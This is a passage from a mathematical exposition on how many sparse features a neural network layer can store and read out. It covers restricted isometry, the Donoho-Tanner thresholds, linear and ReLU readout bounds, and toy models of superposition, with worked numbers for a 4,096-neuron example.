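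$$(1 - \delta)\|x\|^2 \leq \|Wx\|^2 \leq (1 + \delta)\|x\|^2$$

for every $x$ with at most $m$ nonzero entries. In words, the layer roughly preserves the length of every sparse list of feature values. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced this kind of condition in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, where they called it the uniform uncertainty principle.

For $m = 2k$, the condition is a quantitative version of linear independence. Independence means that $\|Wx\|$ is nonzero for every nonzero $x$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and restricted isometry gives a lower bound on $\|Wx\|$ relative to $\|x\|$. Levine quotes a theorem, with the sharp constant due to Cai and Zhang, that basis pursuit recovers every input with at most $k$ active features if the distortion at order $2k$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$.

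The condition also protects against noise. If two inputs each have at most $k$ active features, their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. With a distortion below $1/\sqrt{2}$, their activations are therefore at least 0.54 times as far apart as their feature values. Small errors in the activations then can't make very different inputs look alike, which can happen with the directions $(1, t_j)$. A version of basis pursuit for noisy activations requires $Wz$ to be close to $h$ instead of equal to it. Under the condition, its error grows only in proportion to the noise.

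Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once the number of neurons is a large enough multiple of $k \ln(n/k)$. Candès, Justin Romberg and Tao and, separately, David Donoho established this scaling in 2006. Compressed sensing, the field that grew from it, uses it to reconstruct images from fewer measurements than pixels. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* restates the result for features and neurons, where the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to the number of active features but only logarithmically with the number of features available. If the features are instead read with a single fixed set of weighted sums, the number of neurons needed grows almost as fast as $k^2$.

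For the running example, $k \ln(n/k)$ is $50 \cdot \ln 20{,}000 \approx 495$, well below the 4,096 neurons available, but the number of neurons needed is a multiple of this quantity. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) quotes for comparison a bound by Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin, which guarantees recovery with about $11.66\, k \ln(4.48\, n/k)$ neurons, apart from a small correction. The bound requires about 6,650 neurons for 50 active features, and with 4,096 neurons it covers fewer than 30. It scales far better than the coherence guarantee, but at this size an explicit bound of this kind does no better than the coherence guarantee's 32 active features.

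Restricted isometry is also hard to confirm for a particular matrix. Computing coherence requires checking 500 billion pairs of directions, which a computer can do. Checking restricted isometry at order 100 directly would require examining about $10^{442}$ sets of 100 directions. Mathematicians therefore mostly prove it for random matrices, and researchers can't simply measure it in a trained network.

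### The threshold for random directions

The bounds so far are sufficient conditions, so recovery might still be possible well beyond them. Donoho and Tanner found the actual limit for random directions.

Their method is geometric. The lists of feature values whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a polytope, the higher-dimensional analogue of an octahedron, with one pair of opposite corners for each feature. An input with $k$ active features lies, after rescaling, on a face with $k$ corners. The matrix $W$ projects the polytope into the space of activations, and basis pursuit recovers the input if and only if its face stays on the surface of the projected polytope. In the three-neuron layer, the edge between "French" and "date" ends up inside the projected polytope, behind the edge between "dog" and "question". The recovery problem therefore becomes counting the faces that stay on the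 surface after a random projection.

The answer is a sharp threshold. When $n$ is much larger than $d$ and both are large, nearly all patterns of $k$ active features survive if $k$ is below

$$k^* \approx \frac{d}{2 \ln(n/d)}$$

and above it this is no longer true. In the running example, $n/d \approx 244$ and $\ln 244 \approx 5.5$, so the formula gives a limit of about 372 active features. The formula is an approximation for small $d/n$, but it is very good here, since solving for the exact threshold numerically gives 373. The example's 50 active features are well below the limit. For them, about 720 neurons would be enough.

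The limit of 373 applies to typical patterns. If basis pursuit has to succeed for every pattern, including the most awkward ones, the corresponding formula is

$$k \approx \frac{d}{2e \ln\!\big(n / (d\sqrt{\pi})\big)}$$

which gives about 153. Donoho and Tanner note that this formula approaches the true threshold slowly from above, so the real limit at this size is lower. They also argue that the threshold for typical patterns is the one that matters in experiments, because the rare patterns that fail are so rare that nobody encounters them by chance.

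Some features tend to be active together in a text. French text contains French names, and a recipe mentions food. This need not matter if the feature directions are random and independent of which features occur together, because correlated patterns are then no more likely than others to be among the rare ones where recovery fails. It matters if training has placed features that occur together in related directions, which it could easily do.

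The theory assumes that the directions are random, with each entry of $W$ drawn independently from a normal distribution. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, solved millions of linear programs with many other kinds of random matrices, including some whose entries are far from independent. The thresholds looked the same by eye, but a careful statistical analysis found small differences that shrank as the problems grew. They had no proof of why so many kinds of matrices agree, and posed which ones do as an open problem.

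They also report an earlier experiment by Donoho and Victoria Stodden with a different decoder, forward stepwise regression, which repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit. With 200 candidate features and some noise, it failed abruptly at roughly the same threshold. So the limit isn't specific to basis pursuit, although an exhaustive search with exact arithmetic could recover many more active features, up to 2,048 for suitable directions.

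### Nonnegative values

Many features are naturally zero or positive. A feature for dogs, for example, is zero when a text doesn't mention a dog and positive when it does. An observer who knows this can reject any list of feature values with a negative entry, and basis pursuit then minimises the sum of the values without taking absolute values.

This raises the thresholds for random directions, most clearly when $n$ isn't much larger than $d$:

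| Limit on active features | Values of either sign | Nonnegative values |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many features as neurons, typical patterns | $0.385\,d$ | $0.558\,d$ |
| Twice as many features as neurons, every pattern | $0.089\,d$ | $0.134\,d$ |
| Running example, typical patterns | 373 | 421 |
| Running example, every pattern | below 153 | below 178 |

For very small $d/n$, both columns have the same leading formula for typical patterns, which Donoho and Tanner call surprising. But with 244 features per neuron, knowing the signs still raises the limit by about 13%.

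Nonnegativity also changes the uniqueness condition. Two nonnegative inputs with at most $k$ active features produce the same activations only if their difference $v$ has at most $k$ positive and at most $k$ negative entries. A dependence with more than $k$ entries of the same sign therefore can't make two such inputs indistinguishable. For example, red, green and blue, placed at 120° in a plane, could unambiguously represent every color with at most two primaries because their only dependence has three entries of the same sign. If values could be negative, red plus green would produce the same point as a negative amount of blue.

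For special directions, nonnegativity can even make the minimisation unnecessary. Take the directions $(1, t_j, t_j^2, \dots, t_j^{d-1})$ again. A weighted sum of the activations, with weights $q_0, \dots, q_{d-1}$, equals

$$\sum_j x_j\, q(t_j), \qquad q(t) = q_0 + q_1 t + \dots + q_{d-1} t^{d-1}$$

If $2k \leq d - 1$, we can choose $q(t)$ to be the product of $(t - t_i)^2$ over the $k$ active features. The weighted sum is then zero for the true input. Any other feature, if active, would add a positive amount that nonnegative values could not cancel. So no other nonnegative list of values, sparse or not, produces the same activations. With 4,096 neurons, this holds for any set of up to 2,047 active features.

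As before, this requires extreme precision. With one active feature, three neurons and a million values of $t_j$ spaced evenly between 0 and 1, a neighbouring feature with value 1 would change the weighted sum by only $10^{-12}$.

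## What linear and ReLU readouts can recover

Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each input, which takes far more computation than one layer of a network performs. A neuron in the next layer takes a single weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. A linear probe uses the weighted sum alone or compares it with a threshold. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder also uses a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinearity. Several layers might do better, and *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative methods for sparse recovery. But the very next layer can use a feature only if a single-layer readout can recover it.

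### Two features in one neuron

The smallest case is a layer with one neuron and two on/off features. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. The first has direction $+1$ and the second has direction $-1$, so the activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$.

Suppose a linear readout estimates $x_1$ as $ch$ plus a small constant. The estimate should be 1 when only the first feature is on, where $ch = c$, and 0 when only the second is on, where $ch = -c$. These two inputs are equally common, so the best choice is $c = 1/2$, which is off by about a half on both.

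Shi and colleagues give the exact result for any $p$. Each feature has the variance $p(1-p)$, the activation has twice that variance, and the covariance of $x_1$ with $h$ is $p(1-p)$. The best linear readout therefore explains

$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p) \cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

of each feature's variance. Sparsity doesn't help. Rarer features cause fewer errors, but they also have less variance to explain, and the two shrink in proportion.

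A ReLU readout estimates the features as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. It is exact whenever at most one feature is on. When both are on, the activation is 0 and the readout reports both as absent. This happens with probability $p^2$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The total expected squared error for the two features is $2p^2$. The network could instead use the neuron only for the first feature and always output zero for the second, with a total error of $p$.

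| $p$ | Variance explained, linear | Variance explained, ReLU | Total error when sharing | Total error when dropping one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 89% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

By this comparison, sharing gives a lower error than dropping for every $p$ below $1/2$. The comparison slightly favors sharing, because a network that drops a feature can output the feature's average value $p$ instead of 0 and reduce the error to $p(1-p)$. Sharing is then better only below $p = 1/3$, which is also where the ReLU readout starts to beat the linear one.

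A low score for a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from a layer. The score also depends on the probe's task. The weighted sum that explains only half of the variance still orders the inputs usefully, since a threshold of $1/2$ on $h$ detects the first feature on every input except those where both features are on.

A ReLU readout can also fail to recover values that the activations determine. In the red, green and blue example, the directions are 120° apart in a plane, so any two have an inner product of $-1/2$. When only one color is present, the other two readings are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the result is exact. But when red is 1 and green is 0.25, the reading for green is $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$, and the ReLU sets that to zero too. The point in the plane still determines both values, as it does for any mixture of at most two of the colors, but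 this readout can't recover them.

### One linear map for every sparse input

An average score forgives errors on rare inputs. The theorems in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* set a stricter standard. They require feature directions $w_i$ and readout directions $v_i$ such that

$$|v_i \cdot h - x_i| < \varepsilon$$

for every feature $i$ and every input with at most $k$ active features, whose values lie between $-1$ and 1. A designer may choose the feature and readout directions together, but they then stay fixed for all inputs.

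On the order of $k^2 \log n$ neurons are enough for this. Since the interference on a tied reading is at most $k\mu$, a coherence $\mu$ below $\varepsilon/k$ keeps every reading within $\varepsilon$. Random directions meet this condition once $d$ is about $4k^2 \ln n / \varepsilon^2$. In the running example, with a tolerance of $1/2$, that is about 553,000 neurons for 50 active features. With 4,096 neurons, the same argument covers only four active features. The total number of features enters only through its logarithm, so the number of neurons needed depends mostly on how many features are active at once.

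Could a cleverer choice of directions avoid the $k^2$? Hardly, according to the paper's main result. For a fixed tolerance, the number of neurons must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{n}{k}$$

The proof looks for a feature whose readout many other features disturb. Suppose that $2k$ features each contribute more than $\varepsilon/k$, in absolute value, to the reading of feature $i$. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign. If exactly those $k$ features are active with value 1, the reading of feature $i$ is off by more than $\varepsilon$, and the readout fails. It remains to show that a layer with too few neurons must contain such a feature:

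1. Take any group of $r$ features and list the responses of their readouts to their directions in an $r \times r$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are near 1, and its rank is at most $d$.
2. By Alon's theorem, if all the other entries were at most $\varepsilon/k$ in size, the rank would have to be at least of order $(k^2/\log k) \log r$. If $d$ is smaller than that, every group of $r$ features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$.
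3. Draw a link between every two features that interfere this much. By Turán's theorem, if every group of $r$ features contains a link, there must be at least about $n^2/2r$ links.
4. Some readout then has at least $n/2r - 1/2$ disturbing features. Setting $r = n/(4k+1)$ makes this number exactly $2k$.

In the running example, $r$ is about 4,975, and the argument gives roughly 100 million interfering pairs and one readout disturbed by 100 features. Step 2 is why the proof examines groups, since applying Alon's theorem to all million features at once would yield only a single interfering pair.

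We can't calculate how many neurons our layer needs from the lower bound, because its constant is unspecified. Our layer also doesn't meet the bound's condition that $\varepsilon$ exceed $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.79 here, since our tolerance is $1/2$. The bound is useful mainly for showing how the requirement grows. Doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the neurons that a linear readout needs, but only about doubles the number that basis pursuit needs.

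### Adding a threshold

The paper extends the lower bound to readouts with a bias and an activation function, which real readouts usually have, although the two-feature example might suggest that the bound would fail for them. If features are on or off, and a fixed threshold on a weighted sum must classify each feature correctly for every input with at most $k$ active features, the required number of neurons is again of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$. Adding a bias and then applying an increasing activation function doesn't change this, because neither step reverses the order of two weighted sums. If the result separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, some threshold on the weighted sum does too.

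The extension concerns only on/off features and correct classification on every allowed input, so it doesn't limit how well a ReLU performs on average. This makes it consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU loses its advantage on the one input that activates both features. The extension also doesn't settle what a two-layer readout could do. The theorem's stated condition is $k < \sqrt{n}$, but the proof applies Alon's theorem to groups of more than $k^2$ features, which requires $n > k^2(4k+1)$. The running example satisfies both conditions.

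Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout that Elhage and colleagues used in their toy models,

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

for on/off features. They ask only that $\hat{x}$ be positive for exactly the features that are on. For this readout, one can test a known set of directions exactly. An absent feature has its highest reading when the $k$ features that overlap with it most positively are on. A present feature has its lowest reading when the $k-1$ features that overlap with it most negatively are on as well. A bias that works for every pattern exists if and only if, for each feature, the first reading is below the second. With directions of length one, this means that the $k$ largest positive overlaps and the $k-1$ largest negative ones must add up to less than 1 in absolute value.

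Unlike restricted isometry, this condition can be checked from the inner products alone. For a typical feature among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlaps add up to about 0.92 at $k = 7$ and 1.06 at $k = 8$. A few features have larger sums than the typical one, so the limit on $k$ for the whole layer is six or seven. The Kerdock directions, whose overlaps are all 0 or $\pm 1/64$, satisfy the condition up to $k = 32$.

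The coherence guarantee for basis pursuit with the same directions also gives 32. If all overlaps are at most $\mu$, the test succeeds when $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, which rearranges to the guarantee's condition, $k < \frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. So the guarantee alone doesn't show that basis pursuit outperforms a threshold for on/off features. The evidence for its advantage comes from restricted isometry and from Donoho and Tanner's thresholds.

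### Fifty directions in 25 dimensions

The worst case is easy to calculate for an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap $\mu$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if such a frame has more than $d + 1$ directions, the limit is $\lfloor \lceil 1/\mu \rceil / 2 \rfloor$. This is about $\sqrt{d}/2$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$, because $1/\mu$ is then close to $\sqrt{d}$. The proof uses the fact that each direction, with at most one exception, has fairly balanced numbers of positive and negative overlaps with the others, so an adversary can find enough of both.

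Their example has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with all overlaps equal to $1/7$ or $-1/7$. If $k$ features are on, an absent feature can read as high as $k/7$, and a present one as low as $1 - (k-1)/7$:

| Features on | Highest reading of an absent feature | Lowest reading of a present feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/7 | 5/7 |
| 4 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| 6 | 6/7 | 2/7 |

The guarantee therefore covers at most three active features. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show an input with six active features, and a threshold of $6/7$ separates these perfectly from the other 44. After subtracting the threshold, they multiply the outputs by $7/3$ to bring the positive ones close to 1.

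The picture shows that a readout can succeed beyond the guarantee, but it is a favourable case. Every active feature must have a readout of at least $8/7$ to clear that threshold. If the signs of the overlaps behaved like coin flips, about 6% of patterns with six active features would meet this condition. A threshold of $5/7$ would separate about 18% of them, so most patterns of six would still fail at this small size.

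### Typical inputs

In larger layers, patterns that line up many overlaps with the same sign become a tiny minority. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also analyse inputs on which each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the others. They choose the bias

$$b_i = -\frac{1}{2} - p \sum_{j \neq i} w_i \cdot w_j$$

for directions of length one. The sum corrects for the average interference. What the ReLU receives for feature $i$ is then

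$$\left(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)(x_j - p)$$

The first part is $1/2$ if the feature is on and $-1/2$ if it is off. The readout is right whenever the second part, which averages zero, is smaller than $1/2$ in absolute value. A standard inequality for sums of independent terms limits how often the second part is larger than this. If the directions form a tight frame with low coherence, and the expected number of active features $k = pn$ is well below $d/\log n$, the readout is correct for all $n$ features at once with high probability.

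If the directions also sum to zero, the bias is the same for every feature, $-1/2 + k/n$. Training similar toy models also produces nearly equal, negative biases, though it minimises squared error instead of classification mistakes.

With its explicit constants, the theorem covers fewer active features than the formula suggests. In the running example, $d/\ln n$ is about 296. But with the Kerdock directions and a 99% chance of reading every feature correctly, the theorem covers an expected 16 active features, fewer than the 32 for which the worst-case test succeeds on every pattern. The theorem does better than the worst-case test in wider layers. With 65,536 neurons and directions of the same kind, it covers about 370, compared with 128 in the worst case. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem covers none, because it requires a coherence below about 0.04 and these directions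 have a coherence of about 0.11.

Vompa treats random directions in a different way. The set of $k$ active features is fixed first, and only then does chance determine the directions. Without noise, every reading of every feature is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2n}{\delta}$$

The number of neurons needed grows in proportion to $k$, even though the readout is just a weighted sum without a ReLU. For 50 active features, a tolerance of $1/2$ and a failure probability of 1%, the bound requires about 7,600 neurons, compared with 553,000 for the version that must work on every pattern. With 4,096 neurons, the bound covers 26 active features.

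The guarantee limits how many layers can fail often, even though it fixes the input before the layer and a trained network has its directions before it sees any text. The limit follows because the probability of failure is an average over layers. If the failure rate over layers and inputs together is 1%, at most one layer in ten can fail on more than 10% of its inputs. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, using 40,000 trials for each setting. A normal approximation to the interference predicted the observed failure rate more accurately as failures became rarer. The guarantee assumes that directions are spread uniformly and independently of the active features, which Vompa concedes may not hold in language models.

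### Why the limits differ

The limits on $k$ of order $\sqrt{d}$ and $d/\log n$ both come from bounding a sum of $k$ overlaps, each of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a worst-case pattern, all the overlaps have the same sign and add up to about $k/\sqrt{d}$, which stays below a fixed threshold only if $k$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d}$. In a typical pattern, the signs vary and the sum has size $\sqrt{k/d}$. The largest of $n$ such sums is only about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ times greater, so $k$ can be of order $d/\log n$.

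Random directions have a slightly lower worst-case limit, because each feature has some unusually close neighbours. This limit on $k$ is of order $\sqrt{d/\log n}$, which comes from setting $d$ equal to the upper bound $k^2 \log n$ and solving for $k$. Equiangular frames avoid the logarithmic factor without contradicting the lower bound for linear readouts. Such a frame has at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions, so when $k$ is near $\sqrt{d}$, $\log(n/k)$ is at most about 3 times $\log k$, and the lower bound is only of order $k^2$.

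One result may therefore seem to allow far more active features than another only because fewer inputs count as failures under its standard. The right standard depends on the use. For a probe, an average over ordinary text may be enough. But someone who chooses inputs to mislead a readout can look for the rare patterns that make it fail, so the worst-case limit applies.

### Fifty active features in the running example

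None of these guarantees for simple readouts covers 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions. In that case, if the feature directions are random, each active feature has the value 1 and the readout is tied, the readout for an absent feature contains only interference. This interference is approximately normal with mean zero and, as before, a standard deviation of about 0.11.

With a threshold of $1/2$, an absent feature causes a false alarm if its interference exceeds 4.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about three in a million. Since 999,950 features are absent, the readout wrongly marks about three of them as present on a typical input. It misses an active feature on only about one input in 8,000, when interference from the other 49 falls below $-1/2$.

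So the list of reported features usually contains the 50 correct ones and about three false alarms, which means about 94% of the reported features are correct. This is a good result for many purposes, but only about 5% of inputs produce no false alarms.

The threshold of $1/2$ treats the two kinds of mistake equally, although absent features outnumber active ones by 20,000 to 1. A threshold of 0.6 works better here. False alarms then occur on about one input in 35 and misses on about one in 157, so roughly 97% of inputs have no mistakes. A ReLU readout can apply this threshold with a bias of $-0.6$. The bias reduces an active feature's reading from about 1 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 restores the original scale.

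The ReLU readout has a much lower squared error than a purely linear one. Reporting every feature as absent gives a total squared error of 50 per input. The tied linear readout gives about 12,200, nearly all of it from small false signals on absent features. Because of the rank bound, even the best linear readout explains less than half a percent of the variance. The ReLU readout with a bias of $-0.6$ has a total error of about 3.7 and explains more than 92% of the variance.

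The remaining error is on the active features, where the ReLU can't remove it. Their interference has a standard deviation of 0.11 before the rescaling and 0.27 after it. This hardly matters for a feature that is either on or off, but it matters a great deal if the feature's value carries information. A feature with a value of 0.5 would usually fall below the threshold and be set to zero. Basis pursuit, applied to the same layer, would recover all 50 values exactly on nearly every input.

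### Storing features and computing new ones

A million readouts of this kind need a million weighted sums of 4,096 activations, or about 4.1 billion weights. The bounds on storage exclude these weights. If the next layer of the network also has 4,096 neurons, it can compute only 4,096 weighted sums. For this reason, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* suggests that layers must do more than extract individual features.

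In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) ask how many features a network can compute when both its inputs and outputs are in superposition. In one task, the network takes on/off features and computes new ones, each of which is on when two particular inputs are both on, such as "the text is French and it is a question". In another, the network permutes the features, moving the signal for each one to the direction of another.

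Their lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks. Suppose one network design must handle every task in such a family, with only its weights changing from task to task. Different tasks then need different weights, so the weights must contain at least as many bits as it takes to specify a task. There are $n!$ ways to permute $n$ features, and specifying one takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits. A layer that connects $d$ neurons to $d$ others has $d^2$ weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight and a fixed number of layers, $n \log n$ can be at most of order $d^2$, so the number of features is at most of order

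$$\frac{d^2}{\log d}$$

When the number of features active at once is fixed, storing $n$ features requires only on the order of $\log n$ neurons. The number of features stored can therefore grow exponentially with $d$, although the number computed cannot.

One layer with 4,096 neurons and 16 bits per weight has enough bits to specify any permutation of about 12 million features. The same number of neurons can represent at least 10 billion directions with pairwise overlaps of at most 0.15. Our million features are below both numbers, so the bit count doesn't rule out permuting them, but it doesn't show how to do it.

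Adler and Shavit also give a method for permuting features. One could expand the $d$ activations into estimates of all $n$ feature values, reorder these, and compress them back into $d$ activations. Each step is a matrix multiplication, so the three matrices can be multiplied in advance into a single $d \times d$ matrix, and the network never has to hold $n$ numbers. A few layers with biases and ReLUs then remove the interference before it builds up, and the outputs can serve as inputs for the next task.

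The simplest version of the method for pairs of features sends both inputs of a pair to the same random set of neurons, each with a bias of $-1$. Apart from interference, these neurons receive 2 if both inputs are on and at most 1 otherwise, so the ReLU passes a signal only when both are on. Adler and Shavit report that later work found this arrangement in small networks after ordinary training.

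The full construction needs on the order of $\sqrt{n} \log n$ neurons for $n$ output features, close to the lower bound of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$. For a million features, $\sqrt{n} \log_2 n$ is about 20,000 before any constant factor, so the construction doesn't show that 4,096 neurons are enough.

The limit of $d^2/\log d$ rests on several assumptions besides the fixed precision and depth. The task must specify the order of the outputs, as the known bounds are weaker without this requirement. The network must be correct on more than half of the inputs considered. Most importantly, the limit applies to a design that can perform every task in the family. A single task can need a much smaller network. For example, leaving every feature where it is counts as one of the $n!$ permutations and requires no computation.

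Shi and colleagues describe a less trivial case, a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the conjunction of every pair of $n$ features at once. For a fixed number of active features, it needs on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, far more outputs than $d^2/\log d$ allows at that width. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the list of all pairs is always the same and the weights don't have to specify it.

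Adler and Shavit's lower bound holds even when only two input features are active at once, and the basic version of their construction works in that case too. Extending the construction to $k$ active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order $k2^k \log n$. With 50 active features, $2^{50}$ alone is about $10^{15}$, so this method of computing in superposition is useful only when far fewer features are active than in the running example.

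## What fails when many features are active at once

With 50 of a million features active, a ReLU readout of 4,096 neurons makes few mistakes. As more features become active, interference makes the readings unreliable, and eventually different inputs produce the same activations. A researcher who doesn't already know the feature directions may also be unable to find them in the data. A network trained on inputs with many active features may never store most of the features.

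### Different inputs with the same activations

When $n$ exceeds $d$, some changes to the feature values leave the activations unchanged. In the running example, at least 995,904 such changes are linearly independent, so every input shares its activations with a vast number of other inputs. If the true input has few active features, an observer can rule out nearly all the others because they have many more. The observer can't rule them out this way when the true input also has many active features.

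The color layer that Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe, with red, green and blue at 120° in a plane, shows what goes missing. Raising all three values by the same amount doesn't move the point:

| Color | Red, green, blue | Activations | Color with at most two primaries at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | Yellow |
| Pale yellow | 1, 1, 0.5 | (0.25, 0.43) | Dark yellow |
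| Gray | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | (0, 0) | Black |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | Black |

An observer who assumes that at most two primaries are present reads yellow correctly. In the other rows the assumption is false, and the observer in effect subtracts the smallest of the three values from all of them, so white comes out as black. No decoder can tell white from black, because both give it the same input. The error also has no upper limit because, as Shi and colleagues point out, three equally strong features produce zero activations however strong they are.

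Training can still favor this arrangement. A network that stores $n$ features in $n-1$ dimensions loses one combination of feature values. Elhage and colleagues argue that if the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best one to lose is the equal combination of all of them. This gives a triangle for three features and a tetrahedron for four. The lost input is the one on which all the features are equally active, which hardly ever occurs when features are sparse.

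When more than $d$ features are active, their directions are linearly dependent. The features' values can then change in combination without changing the activations, so even an observer who knew exactly which features were active couldn't work out their values. In the running example, this starts at 4,097 active features. With 2,049 to 4,095 active features, collisions must exist, but they affect only exceptional combinations of values if the directions are in general position.

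This argument doesn't apply to features that are only on or off, because their values can't shift by small amounts. For these features, the limit comes from the precision of the activations.

### Interference from 500 active features

A readout can fail long before collisions matter. With random directions and active features of value 1, the interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$. It grows slowly with $k$, but the number of absent features that cross a fixed threshold grows very fast:

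| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | Absent features above 1/2 | Active features below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | almost none |
| 200 | 0.22 | 11,800 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 76,000 | 38 |

When 500 features are active, more than 99% of the features reported as present are absent. Raising the threshold doesn't make the readout reliable. A threshold of 1 misses half of the active features and still reports about 2,100 absent ones as present. Reducing false alarms to one per input requires a threshold of about 1.66, which only about 15 of the 500 active features exceed.

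For 500 active features, with a tolerance of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's guarantee for linear readouts requires about 76,000 neurons. Five hundred active features also exceed the limit of basis pursuit for typical inputs in this layer, which is about 373, or 421 if the values are nonnegative.

The information may still be in the activations. Specifying which 500 features are active takes about 6,200 bits. With evenly spread directions, each activation is a sum of 500 terms of size 1/64 and carries at most about 5.5 bits. The whole layer could therefore carry more than 22,000 bits. This doesn't prove that the patterns are distinguishable, but it gives no reason to think they have merged the way white and black do. An exhaustive search might find the right pattern when a threshold can't.

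### When the data no longer reveal the directions

All these decoders use the feature directions, which researchers have to infer from a sample of a trained network's activations. Shi and colleagues distinguish reading values through known directions from identifying unknown directions. Dense activity makes both harder, but in different ways.

With sparse activity, the directions show up in the data. If only one primary is present at a time, the activations of the color layer lie on three spokes, and a scatter plot reveals the directions at a glance. With many independent features active, each activation is a sum of many small contributions, and by the central limit theorem such sums approach a normal distribution. A normal distribution is completely described by its mean and its covariance. If every feature has variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance of the activations is

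$$\text{Cov}(h) = \sigma^2\, WW^\top$$

The mean adds only one weighted sum of the directions, or nothing if the features average zero. In that case, any other matrix with the same $WW^\top$ explains the data equally well. There are infinitely many, because for every $n \times n$ rotation $Q$

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = W QQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

If the values of the three colors were normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, the activations would form a round cloud without spokes, because $WW^\top = 1.5\, I$. Turning the triangle by 40° would give the same cloud. Five directions of length 0.77 in a pentagon would also give it, as would two perpendicular directions of length 1.22. We therefore couldn't determine the directions or the number of features from the activations.

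Real activations never reach the limit, so the question is how faint the traces become. A useful measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3. Anything above 3 along some direction suggests that rare, large contributions lie along it. In the running example, with evenly spread random directions, the kurtosis along a true feature direction exceeds that along a typical random direction by about

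$$\frac{k/n}{(k/d)^2} = \frac{d^2}{nk}$$

The numerator on the left is the feature's own contribution to the excess, and the denominator is the squared variance of the interference. The difference is about 0.34 with 50 active features and 0.034 with 500. Sampling error in kurtosis shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs, so confirming one suspected direction takes about 2,000 inputs with 50 active features and 200,000 with 500. Finding a direction nobody suspects is even harder.

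Individual neurons reveal even less. With 50 active features, a single neuron's kurtosis exceeds 3 by only about 0.02, so its activations already look almost exactly Gaussian.

### What small networks store

The collisions and interference above concern directions that already exist. Elhage and colleagues asked which directions training produces. Their main toy network compresses $n$ feature values into $d$ activations, $h = Wx$, and reconstructs them as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Each feature is independently active with probability $p$, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

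$$\sum_i I_i\, (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance that the experimenters assign to feature $i$.

In the smallest example, a network has two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When every feature is always active, the trained network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is active with probability $p = 0.2$, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At $p = 0.1$, it stores all five features, with their directions forming a pentagon.

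A network with 20 features and five dimensions behaves similarly. With dense features, $W^\top W$ is the identity matrix for the five most important features and zero for the rest. For each dropped feature, the bias equals the feature's average value, so the network outputs that constant whatever the input is. As $p$ falls, less important features begin to share dimensions, and the most important ones do so last. A version with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave nearly the same result at a larger scale. A control network without the ReLU stores only the most important features at every $p$.

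A dropped feature is a more serious loss than a noisy reading, because no decoder or amount of data can recover a value that the activations never encoded.

### The loss, split by the number of active features

To see why density matters so much, Elhage and colleagues group the inputs by how many features are active. The average loss becomes

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\, L_k$$

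where $L_k$ is the average loss on inputs with exactly $k$ active features. The term $L_0$ only penalises positive biases. For a single active feature with value 1, the loss has two parts, summed over which feature is active:

$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2$$

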